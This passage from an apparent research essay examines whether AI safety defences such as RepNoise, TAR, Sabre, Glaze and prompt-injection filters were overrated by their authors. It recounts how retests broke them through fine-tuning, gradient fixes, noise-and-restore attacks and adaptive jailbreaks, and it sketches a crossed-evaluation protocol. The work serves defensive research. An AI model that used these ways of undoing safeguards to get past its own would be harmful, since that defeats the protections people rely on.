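Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original team's model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code always presented them in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original team had reported them accurately. But at two of the three training speeds, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

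TAR failed in a similar way. Its developers measured how well a retrained model answered multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. For three of their attacks, they reported scores of at most about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each of these attacks five times, and each produced a score above 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score. The attacks also worked more consistently when the team replaced the original training code with a standard public program, so an exact copy of the original attack would have revealed less.

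The results above are for a newer version of the model, which TAR's developers had asked Qi and colleagues to test. The request was fair, because the newer version fixed a fault in the older one, whose score rose above 45% without any retraining when the questions were put in the model's normal chat format. But the newer version reacted badly to harmless biology questions, and retraining could still undo its protection.

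*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, thanks five of the researchers who later retested the method, including Qi, Wei and Carlini, for useful discussions. It describes TAR as the first method to withstand the tests its developers considered. Qi and colleagues did not accuse TAR's developers of misreporting, and acknowledged that both defences were early attempts at a hard problem.

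The argument over Sabre was less friendly. The Sabre paper reported that the defence cut attack success on small colour photos from 29% to 11%. Carlini found that a line in the test code replaced the gradient that attacks follow with a much less useful estimate. After he removed that line, attacks succeeded every time.

The Sabre team accepted this result but added a step that rounded the pixel values. They told Carlini they had always intended to include this step and had left it out of the paper because it was unimportant. Carlini changed one more line and broke the new version on the colour photos, using a model he had trained himself because the team could not supply theirs. They objected that the correction was incomplete and that his model needed different adjustments. In late May 2024 they released further changes and their own trained model, whose accuracy Carlini reduced to zero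 the same day.

The objection about the model was reasonable, and testing the official model settled it. The two sides never agreed on what the original test should have covered. The Sabre team wrote that "adaptive attacks" had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks, and that designing an attack specifically for Sabre was outside the paper's scope. Carlini replied that the paper had never given this definition. This account of the dispute is Carlini's, though it includes the team's written response to an advance copy of his criticisms.

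In a dispute over Glaze, the Glaze team rebuilt the attack on its own tool. Glaze makes small changes to artists' pictures so that image generators cannot easily learn to copy their style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested such tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Their attack adds noise to a protected picture and then uses an AI model to restore it. They sent their findings to the Glaze team before publishing.

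The team behind Glaze wrote its own version of the attack and confirmed that it largely removed the protection of the tool's first version and had some effect on the second. It also reported that the attack often badly damaged the pictures, especially faces and textured art. The attackers then shared their code, which produced better-looking images than the Glaze team's version. That version had overstated the damage to the art and so made the attack seem less of a threat than it was. The Glaze team acknowledged this publicly and added the new results to its note.

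The Glaze team also released an updated version of Glaze, which it describes as stronger but not perfect. The remaining disagreement is whether imperfect protection is worth offering. The team reads the attack paper as arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answers that spam filters and virus scanners are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

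## Does the finding from biology and statistics carry over?

Retests have found that many AI defences are weaker than their introducing papers suggested. They have not established that the authors' own choices made those defences look good, which is what the work in biology and statistics would lead one to expect. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. In biology and statistics, new methods tend to do worse in neutral comparisons than in the papers that introduce them.
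2. Four mechanisms can explain this. Authors fit the study design to the method or the method to the design, later users know the method less well, and later tests fall outside its intended use.
3. The same mechanisms affect AI defences.
4. Nothing about security cancels these effects, or is so much larger that it hides them.

If all four are true, a defence should usually have a lower attack success rate (ASR) on its own authors' attack suite than on one chosen by a rival defence's authors, after adjusting for each suite's difficulty.

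### How well the premises hold up

The evidence from other fields is good but narrow. The survey by Buchka and colleagues covered methods for one type of DNA data, and the cross-design experiment by Nießl and colleagues tested only four methods. Most of the other surveys only counted how often authors declared their own method the best. A similar pattern probably exists in many fields, but its size could vary a lot.

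The four mechanisms are a plausible explanation, although nobody has measured how much each contributes. Only the two kinds of fitting make the original result too good. It is therefore easier to argue that defences will do worse in other people's tests than to argue that their authors were over-optimistic.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives direct evidence that developers can fit a defence to its test data without noticing. Fomin trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity as it reads them. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets. In the usual test, a classifier trains on part of every dataset and then sorts the rest. On a Llama model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in this test, so it ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on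 the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means that ranking mistakes became about 22 times as common. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing where a prompt came from was enough to classify it. This explained only part of the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Several standard remedies failed to close the gap.

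This is probably the closest parallel to the biology results, because the attacks on the classifiers were no stronger in the second test. Fomin treats the problem as separate from the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues studied. But these classifiers were Fomin's own, so the experiment can't measure how much published defences have benefited from the same weakness in testing. A missing dataset may also contain a kind of attack that none of the others had, in which case the classifier faced a new task.

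The other mechanisms have affected defences too. A perplexity filter would look nearly perfect on a suite of gibberish attacks. The settings Luo and Han chose may have weakened in-context defence. Circuit Breakers did badly in long conversations, which the paper introducing it had not tested. These individual cases don't show how common such problems are.

The premise that nothing about security cancels or hides the effect is the most doubtful.

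### Average and worst-case performance

Biologists usually want to know how well a method works on average. The criteria for the two cancer methods in the cross-design experiment were counts and averages over data sets, so a method could fail completely on one of 34 data sets and still come first. A single failure matters more to a company that relies on a defence, because an attacker who finds the failure can keep exploiting it.

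*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why worst-case performance is much harder to measure than average performance. A few hundred random cases are often enough to estimate the average. But if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker may be able to find one directly.

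Testers can approximate the worst case by counting a goal as lost if any attack in the suite succeeds on it. Let M be 1 for a goal that at least one attack achieved and 0 for any other goal. With n goals:

ASR = (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ) / n

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends this rule for testing image classifiers. The common alternative, reporting only the most successful single attack, can greatly understate how often an attacker would succeed. If 100 attacks each succeed on a different one of 100 goals, the best single attack scores 1%, but the whole suite scores 100% because an attacker can try them all. Even a suite's score is only a lower limit, because an attack outside the suite might succeed where all of those in it failed.

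Adding an attack to the suite can change an M from 0 to 1, but never from 1 to 0. As long as the tester keeps the earlier results, a larger suite always gives an ASR at least as high. Suppose a paper reports 9% with three attacks, and a later study adds five more and gets 30%. The defence is clearly weaker than it first appeared. But the ASR could have risen just as much if neutral people had chosen the original three attacks, so the rise is not evidence of bias. Success with any of three attacks and success with any of eight are different quantities, of the kind Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing.

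An average over attacks, by contrast, can be lowered by adding weak attacks. The imaginary team at the start had an average ASR of 4% over three attacks. If it added three attacks that never succeed, the average would fall to 2%, but the defence would be just as easy to break.

Swapping suites can raise or lower the ASR. A defence with an ASR of 9% on its own authors' suite might have 2% or 30% on a rival's. If defences consistently did worse after such swaps, even after allowing for suite difficulty, that would be evidence of an own-design effect. Combining the suites would not reveal this effect. If the ASR is 9% on one suite and 30% on the other, the combined ASR must lie between 30% and 39%, whichever suite the defence's authors chose.

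Authors can still influence the result under worst-case scoring, and may have more influence than they do under averaging. Dropping one of 34 data sets usually changes an average only slightly. But suppose nine out of ten attacks never succeed and the tenth achieves 80% of the goals. A team that leaves out the tenth, for whatever reason, will report 0% instead of 80%.

Very strong attacks can hide that influence. If adaptive attackers succeed nearly 100% of the time against every defence, the results look the same no matter whose suite a tester starts from, so the test cannot show whether the original figures were biased. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that language models may be improving on average while hardly improving in the worst case. The biology finding is about average performance, so it is more likely to carry over to tests with fixed attacks than to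 tests with attackers who keep trying.

### What changes between the two tests

Unlike tumours, which don't change when researchers find new ways to classify them, attackers adapt to new defences. If somebody retests a defence two years after publication, the attacks will probably have improved. The attack success rate will then tend to rise whether or not the authors were biased, so it's easy to mistake the effect of better attacks for over-optimism by the authors.

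One way to allow for this is to ask whether the later attack was already possible when the paper appeared. Nasr and colleagues write that they did not need a fundamentally new attack, because existing ideas were enough if applied carefully. The passage of time is therefore a less convincing explanation for the results of the 12 defences they tested, but it may still explain part of the rise. Their search attack was inspired by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that uses language models to improve computer programs, so the tools for it may not have been available when Spotlighting and RPO appeared in 2024.

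Testing two defences on each other's suites only partly solves the problem. A general improvement in attacks makes the later suite harder for both defences, and the additive model allows for that. But the later suite may include an attack built specifically to beat the older defence, which would make the older team look biased. The newer team may also have studied the older suite while developing its defence. The defence would then do well on the older suite too, which could hide any bias in the newer team's own suite.

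Old attacks can also stop working, which lowers the ASR in later tests. In Luo and Han's tests, persona attacks did worse than plain requests on two newer models. A defence that its authors had oversold could therefore seem as good as they claimed if somebody retested it with old attacks on a new model. Testing the model without the defence would show whether the attacks still work, but both tests need to use the same version of the model. As Rando and colleagues point out, companies often update commercial models without saying so.

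Public attack suites may also become training data. A defence trained on a suite will do well in any later test that uses the same suite, even if it does much worse on new prompts, so the later test again hides over-optimism. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall result, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

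These figures are not quite comparable. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets almost everything through would score much better on the public set. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how the filters did on harmful prompts alone. The table gives ranges because Young does not report the results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

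| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop remains very large for the two filters that did best on public prompts. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the reported 26-point drop nearly disappears, because the filter missed most harmful prompts of both kinds.

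Young acknowledges that the drops do not prove developers trained on the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts in a different style, presenting harmful aims as ordinary business or research, and expected that style to get past filters. A filter could therefore do worse on them even if it had never been trained on any of the public ones.

### Benchmarks, judges and the purpose of a defence

Shared benchmarks should reduce the own-design effect, because they leave authors fewer choices. They don't remove it, since teams can still prepare the same data differently, as the PINSPlus and NEMO teams did.

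A shared benchmark also gives every team the same target for tuning. If two teams tune their defences to the same list of requests, both defences will look better than they are, and swapping designs will not reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues found that many existing benchmarks cover only a few kinds of attack and a small set of models, which makes such tuning easier. Nasr and colleagues say that defences that stop almost every attack in a public benchmark often turn out to be some of the easiest to beat with new attacks, but they give no count.

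The lack of an agreed definition of harm can shift the results in either direction. Biology has the same problem to a different degree, because the true subtypes of a cancer are also unknown. Finding a judge's mistakes requires reliable human labels, but Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

Even the prompts can be ambiguous. One that Young counts as an attack asks what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), a question many people would want a chatbot to answer.

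*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that developers train their models to follow different rules. Some benchmarks count respect for copyright as a security property. A defence could have a high attack success rate on such a benchmark because it allows behaviour that its developers never meant to prevent.

Uncertainty about harm gives authors another way to favour their own defence, perhaps by accident. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter may score almost perfectly if it resembles the judge. Suppose that 100 attacks would all produce harmful answers and a filter blocks 80 of them, so the true ASR is 20%. If the judge misses the same kinds of harm as the filter, it will miss all 20 answers that got through, and the team will report an ASR of zero. If the judge also recognises 80% of harmful answers but its mistakes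 are unrelated to the filter's, it will catch about 16 of the 20, and the team will report an ASR of about 16%.

A later test may also fall outside the defence's threat model, which usually raises the ASR without contradicting the original claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist image changes up to a certain size. An attack that measures the changes differently may reveal something useful, but they write that it "is not a break of the defense".

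*GuardNet* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports what may be an extreme case. It tested a detector from the company Protect AI using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The detector scored a perfect 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0 on JBB-Behaviors. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorisation. But the detector is built to find prompt injections, and JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, which contain no injection even when they ask for something harmful. The detector may therefore have been right not to flag them.

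Authors can't use the threat model to excuse every failure, though. Carlini and colleagues argue that authors should assume attackers know how the defence works. A defence may depend on a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A random key could meet those conditions, unlike a design that its developers merely hope nobody will discover.

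### Two hard cases

When a defence later fails, the original paper may be open to several criticisms. Its authors were over-optimistic if neutral researchers asking the same question at the time would have reported a worse result. They were mistaken if their claim is false. Their claim was narrow if it is true but covers only some of the attacks that matter. The table shows how the verdict depends on what they claimed.

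| Claim in the introducing paper | Another kind of attack succeeds | A new gibberish attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| These five gibberish attacks had an ASR of 2% | True but narrow | True but narrow |
| The defence stops gibberish attacks | True but narrow | Mistaken |
| The defence stops jailbreaks | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The authors may also have been over-optimistic in any of these cases. That depends on what neutral testers would have tried.

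**A defence built for one kind of attack fails against another.** Circuit Breakers is a difficult example because its developers meant it to work against any attack. Its later failure in long conversations gives no reason to doubt their results for single prompts. But those results were narrow evidence, and the idea that the defence would work against any attack was at least partly mistaken. To show that the developers were also over-optimistic, a critic would have to show that neutral testers in 2024 would have included attacks spread over several messages.

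Expectations of authors also differ between the fields. Nießl and colleagues think that authors in biostatistics cannot be expected to foresee every possible use of a method. They add that choosing a favourable design is not necessarily questionable, but becomes a problem if authors don't make it clear. Carlini and colleagues ask for more, because they consider the threat model part of the defence itself. They say that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. Researchers who propose a defence therefore have a greater responsibility to say which attacks they are not claiming to stop.

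**Someone breaks a defence with an attack invented after publication.** Athalye and colleagues write that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model, as well as existing ones. By that standard, an attack the authors could not have tried can show that their security claim was wrong. The mistake doesn't make them over-optimistic, because a capable neutral team might have worked just as hard to break the defence at the time, failed, and reached the same conclusion.

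MetaSecAlign shows why it helps to separate the claims. Its developers' figure for static attacks was roughly right, but anyone who concluded from it that the model was secure was wrong. If the adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues used required only existing ideas, a neutral team with enough computing power might have found the weakness when the MetaSecAlign paper came out.

In biology, a method's failure on one new data set makes little difference to a claim about its average performance, but in AI safety, one new attack can refute the claim that a defence is secure. In both fields, though, a single failure can't show whether the authors were neutral.

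### The case for and against

The best reason to expect the finding to carry over is that its causes aren't specific to biology or statistics. They require only that authors want their method to do well, know it better than they know its rivals and can choose how to test it. All of this is true of people who develop AI defences. They may have more room to influence the result, because they choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, and leaving out a single attack can completely change a worst-case result.

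Work on image classifiers gives some evidence that the finding carries over. Croce and Hein used a strong standard suite of attacks, so some drop in accuracy was likely. But the drops varied widely, which suggests that some authors had tested their defences much less severely than others. Rando and colleagues likewise write that the original tests of some language-model defences overestimated the defences' robustness.

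The best objection is that the two fields have measured different things. Buchka and colleagues counted how often a newer method beat an older one, while retests of AI defences have mostly measured how far the ASR rose. If stronger attacks raise the ASR of every defence by about the same amount, a new defence can keep its whole lead over the older ones. Nobody has checked how often that happens. Better attacks, different models and tests outside the threat model might also explain the worse results in retests without any favouritism by the authors.

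Defence authors also know that other researchers may publicly try to break their work, which gives them a reason to test it hard. This incentive has not been enough so far, since Tramèr and colleagues broke image defences that, in nearly all cases, their own authors had already tested with adaptive attacks.

The finding probably carries over to tests with fixed attack suites, because researchers have the same incentives and freedoms there, and Fomin's results show that a defence can depend heavily on its test data even when nobody attacks it harder. There is much less reason to think that the effect is the same size. About a third of the newer methods' lead survived in the survey by Buchka and colleagues, but that fraction can't be assumed to hold for a new defence's lead over its rivals. More of the lead might survive if both teams used the same benchmark, and none of it if the winning team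 had left out the one attack that worked.

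## How a crossed test of safety defences would be run

Researchers could measure the own-design effect in AI defences directly. Nießl and colleagues note that their two-by-two table could be extended to K × K, with each of K methods tested on each of K designs. Six defences would give 36 cells, six with a defence on its own authors' design and 30 with a defence on a rival's. Nobody appears to have run such a test, so the protocol below is a sketch. Most of its rules come from method comparisons in biology and from existing benchmarks.

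### Choosing the defences

The six defences should share a threat model. For example, they might all claim to protect a chatbot from a user who sends prompts and sees only the replies. A defence built to detect instructions injected into documents would do badly on the other five test designs for reasons unrelated to its authors' optimism.

The testers also need a written rule for choosing which defences to test. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, suggest criteria such as free software that installs after reasonable troubleshooting, and they want testers to justify leaving out any widely used method. One fair procedure would be to list every defence from certain conferences that uses the chosen threat model, then draw six at random from those whose code runs. The sample would still favour teams that share working code.

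*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard for image classifiers that excludes three kinds of defence: those that give an attack no gradient to follow, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop for every image. No standard attack tests these reliably, so excluding them makes sense for a ranking. But a crossed test with the same rule might leave out the defences whose results depend most on the choice of attack.

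The testers would then rerun each defence on the test design from its own paper, and set aside any whose attack success rate (ASR) differed from the published figure by more than a margin fixed beforehand, say 10 percentage points. The table should use the ASR from the rerun, because the published figure may be low partly through luck, which the crossed results would not share.

### What to fix before seeing results

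A filter can move to a new target model unchanged, but testers would have to retrain a defence like Circuit Breakers for each model, and someone would have to choose the training settings. Weber and colleagues recommend that testers either know all the methods about equally well or invite the methods' authors to take part and list those who decline. How well a defence works for less expert users also matters, so a crossed test could run each defence once with its published settings and once with settings its authors submit before seeing any results. If the own-design effect were smaller with the authors' submitted settings, inexpert use would explain part of it.

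A crossed test could use one query budget and one judge in all 36 cells. Luo and Han gave equal budgets only to attacks of the same type. Using a single budget and judge would hide any advantage a paper gained from its own judge or from allowing few attempts. But if the testers save all the responses, they can later rescore them with the original judges, or count only the first few attempts, without querying the models again. They should validate the judge separately on defended and undefended systems. Luo and Han's judge agreed with human labels on 90% of sampled responses from defended models and 82% from undefended ones, though the samples were not matched.

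When an attack searches for a prompt that works, the testers have to decide whether to repeat the search against each defence or reuse the saved prompts. Repeating the search takes more work but is fairer, because prompts that one team found by attacking its own defence may work poorly against the other five. Small substitutions in an attack also matter. For example, Luo and Han used Google Translate for an attack that originally used native speakers, and a smaller model than the original to write ReNeLLM's prompts.

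**Exclusions.** The testers need to decide in advance what to do if a defence cannot run on a design or if a design's attacks rarely work.

### Controls and partial swaps

The testers should also run all six designs on each target model without a defence, which adds six cells per model. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack no longer worked on that model. The testers should send harmless requests through every system as well, to check for over-refusal.

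The 2026 paper *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also includes cases with a known effect. Testers could add both checks to a crossed test by running some cells twice and including a filter deliberately tuned to one design. If the analysis failed to find an own-design effect for that filter, it would probably miss subtler ones. Kaplan's method also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, so the testers could conclude that the effect is unimportant, and not merely that they failed to find one.

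With the budget and judge fixed, the designs still differ in their attacks, harmful requests and target models. Testing every combination would take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 runs for each defence, or 1,296 for all six. Replacing one part of each defence's own design at a time with a rival's would take only 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 further runs. This shortcut can miss effects that appear only when two parts change together. NEMO, for instance, did considerably worse only with one mixture of the two papers' designs.

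Luo and Han's whole study took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A crossed test might take a similar amount, but that is a guess, and searching for new attack prompts in every cell could make the total far higher.

### The estimate

The main result would be:

own-design effect = mean of the 30 crossed ASRs − mean of the 6 own ASRs

A positive figure means defences do better on their own authors' designs. In the earlier two-by-two example, it would be 28.5 points. As in that example, differences in defence quality and test difficulty cancel out as long as no cell is missing.

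The larger table can also be used to check the additive model. A two-by-two table has four results, and the model estimates four quantities from them, which leaves no information for a check. With six defences there are 36 results and 12 quantities: the average, five differences between defences, five between designs, and the own-design effect. The remaining information can show whether the own-design effect is about the same for every defence or comes mostly from one of them.

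The testers can also check whether chance could explain the result. Six defences can be paired with six designs in 720 ways, and only one of these pairs every defence with its own authors' design. If defences do no better under their own authors' designs, the average ASR for that pairing should be ordinary among the 720. If it is the lowest, chance is a poor explanation. Two defences allow only two pairings, and the real one would have the lower average half the time by chance, so this test could not rule out chance even for a 28.5-point effect. A result can pass the usual 5% threshold only with at least four defences, which allow 24 pairings.

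### How precise the estimate would be

Each goal either falls to the attack or doesn't. For scores of this kind, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, a measure of how far a result typically strays by chance, as:

standard error = √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / number of goals)

With 100 goals and an ASR of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the ASR. The table compares it with an exact interval, which is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successful attacks.

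| Successes on 100 goals | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 12% to 28% | 13% to 29% |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 0 | 0 points | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

The last row is absurd, because 100 failed attacks can't prove that an attack will never work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against using the usual interval for small tests. It finds that bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, also does poorly on them, and that better intervals are easy to calculate. Many defences are reported to have ASRs near zero on about 100 goals, which is where the choice of interval matters most.

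If all 36 results were independent and near 50%, the own-design effect would have a standard error of √(25/6 + 25/30), or about 2.2 percentage points. The real standard error would be larger, for several reasons.

All six defences face the same goals on a given design, and some goals are easy to achieve whatever the defence. Their results therefore tend to be correlated, which makes a comparison between two defences more precise. If each ASR has a standard error of 5 points, Miller's formulas give an error of 7.1 points for the difference when the results are unrelated, but only 5 when their correlation is 0.5. Three attacks on 100 goals, however, produce 300 verdicts, and treating these as independent would cut the calculated error from 5 points to 2.9. If the attacks all succeed on the same goals, the true error of their average is still 5. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled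 the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Several papers may also use the same public list of goals, so their designs are not independent. The analysis should therefore treat each goal, with all its results across the table, as one unit. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can do much of this. It uses decades-old methods to calculate errors for paired and grouped results.

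Attack success rates near 0% or 100% can also hide an effect. A defence with a rate of 1% on its own test design and 3% elsewhere lets through three times as many attacks elsewhere, but adds only two percentage points to the average. If nearly every attack succeeds against every defence, no effect can appear. The testers could also analyse the odds of attack success, where a rise from 1% to 3% is about as large as one from 50% to 75%. They should choose the main scale beforehand, because the two scales can give different impressions.

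The number of defences limits the test's precision most. Suppose the true own-design effects vary from one defence to another with a standard deviation of 15 points. With only six defences, the average effect would be uncertain by about 16 points in either direction, even with unlimited goals. Twelve defences would reduce that to about 10 points, but would need 144 cells instead of 36. Dividing the twelve defences into four groups of three, and crossing the designs only within each group, would bring the number of cells back to 36. Each defence would then be tested on only two rival designs, but the test would cover twice as many introducing papers as with six defences, and its purpose is to learn about those papers.

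### An adaptive test alongside

A crossed test measures whether a defence looks better under the test design from the paper that introduced it than under other designs. A company cannot tell from the result whether the defence is safe to rely on. MetaSecAlign's published result was roughly right, but the defence still failed against an adaptive attack. Another defence could show a large own-design effect and still stop half of a determined adversary's attacks.

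The testers should attack each of the six defences adaptively and report those results in a separate column, because averaging them into the crossed results could hide the own-design effect.

RobustBench already lists two results for each submitted model. Croce and colleagues run a standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, on the model themselves, and list the resulting accuracy beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found. They also show a warning when part of the suite gives suspicious results. They added it after a k-Winners-Take-All model kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% after 30 restarts of one of the suite's four attacks.

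Two older projects show what can go wrong. DEEPSEC tested many attacks against many defences. Croce and colleagues relay Carlini's criticisms that it averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, and that it tested defences outside their threat models. RobustML relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did, so a crossed test should budget for its own adaptive attackers.

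### Have existing remedies narrowed the gap?

No study appears to have measured optimistic bias in AI defences before and after any reform. The best indirect evidence comes from the RobustBench leaderboard.

In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard's main table, which covers small colour photos, the standard and lowest known accuracies differ for 16 of the 98 defended models. For 12 of them, the lower figure came from the authors' own evaluation, which was slightly stricter than the standard test. In Croce and Hein's earlier survey, by contrast, almost every model did worse than its authors had reported. But the 12 models come from only four papers, whose authors used AutoAttack themselves, so close agreement is to be expected. The leaderboard probably did give authors less room to choose a convenient attack.

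The gap exceeded one point for the other four models, which changed the ranking. One model would rank first with its standard-test score of 75.28%, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it to second. Another fell from fifth to sixteenth. The figures for the remaining 82 models are equal, but this may only mean that nobody tried a stronger attack on them.

A common suite's weaknesses also affect every evaluation that uses it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that simple detectors can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images at the leaderboard's usual settings, and that the attack would therefore rarely succeed in practice. Similarly, Luo and Han's equal budgets make comparisons fairer within one design, but they don't show whether that design favours some defences over others. The same limit applies to *Rethinking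 Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), which runs representative defences in shared code against nine attacks on two models.

Biologists have gone further by hiding the answers. In the DREAM challenges, teams submit predictions to organisers who hold the correct results. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* presents such challenges as a remedy for self-assessment. *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*, written by a team that performed best in one of them, praises the format's fairness but warns that this fairness lasts only while the answers stay hidden. Reuse is convenient, though, and *DREAMTools* lets researchers score new methods on most past challenges. An equivalent for AI defences would keep the goals and attack prompts secret and replace them after each round. This would prevent authors from choosing their own test, but researchers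 would still need a crossed test to find out how much that choice had mattered.

There is less evidence for blinding, mainly because few people try it. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* borrows the idea from clinical trials and suggests that hopes for a particular method may have influenced even some comparisons meant to be neutral. In a crossed test, the analyst could work with coded names, and human labellers need not know which defence produced a response, though a filter's stock refusal would often reveal it. The same paper praises a comparison of two statistical techniques by a team that included experts in both. That seems a good model for involving defence authors, but one example can't show that it reduces bias.

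The evidence on preregistration is disappointing. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not show a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, although they more often included calculations of the sample size needed. Researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and psychology experiments are very different from tests of chatbot filters. The Center for Open Science has published a registration template for comparisons of statistical methods, and *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) examines when registering them is worthwhile.

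Nießl and colleagues add that registration does not stop authors from planning a favourable design. This is less of a problem for a crossed test because it takes its designs from published papers. Registration would still help fix the exclusions and the choice of scale, where the testers keep most of their freedom.

### Could AI agents do the rebuilding?

Getting other people's code to run may be the largest practical obstacle. Even in ordinary benchmarks, testers limit their effort. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* found that 66% of 62 benchmarks in single-cell biology tried only default settings. In *Benchmarking comes of age*, Robinson and Vitek (2019) call for benchmarks that others can extend and for developers to package code so that it runs anywhere.

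AI agents can already rebuild published attacks quickly. The system built by Fang and colleagues took an average of 28.2 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, usually with a success rate close to the published one. Their shared code library also has a standard format for defences, but the agents rebuilt only attacks, and no 2026 project appears to have rebuilt published defences at scale.

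Older evidence suggests that real research code is the difficult part. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent had to get image defences running and then defeat them. It succeeded on 18 of 24 defences written as tidy exercises, but on only 9 of 51 in their original code. Agents have improved greatly since then and would probably do much better now, but they would still need the computing power to retrain a model for every defence that requires it.

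A crossed test would tolerate some rebuilding errors. If an agent's copy of a defence is equally weak on every design, the defence scores worse overall, but the own-design effect doesn't change. An attack that is too weak against all six defences also leaves the effect unchanged. But an agent that keeps adjusting a defence until it matches its published ASR is tuning it to its own authors' design, and could create the effect that the test is meant to measure. The agent should therefore work only from the paper and code, and finish before anyone runs the defence on any of the six designs.
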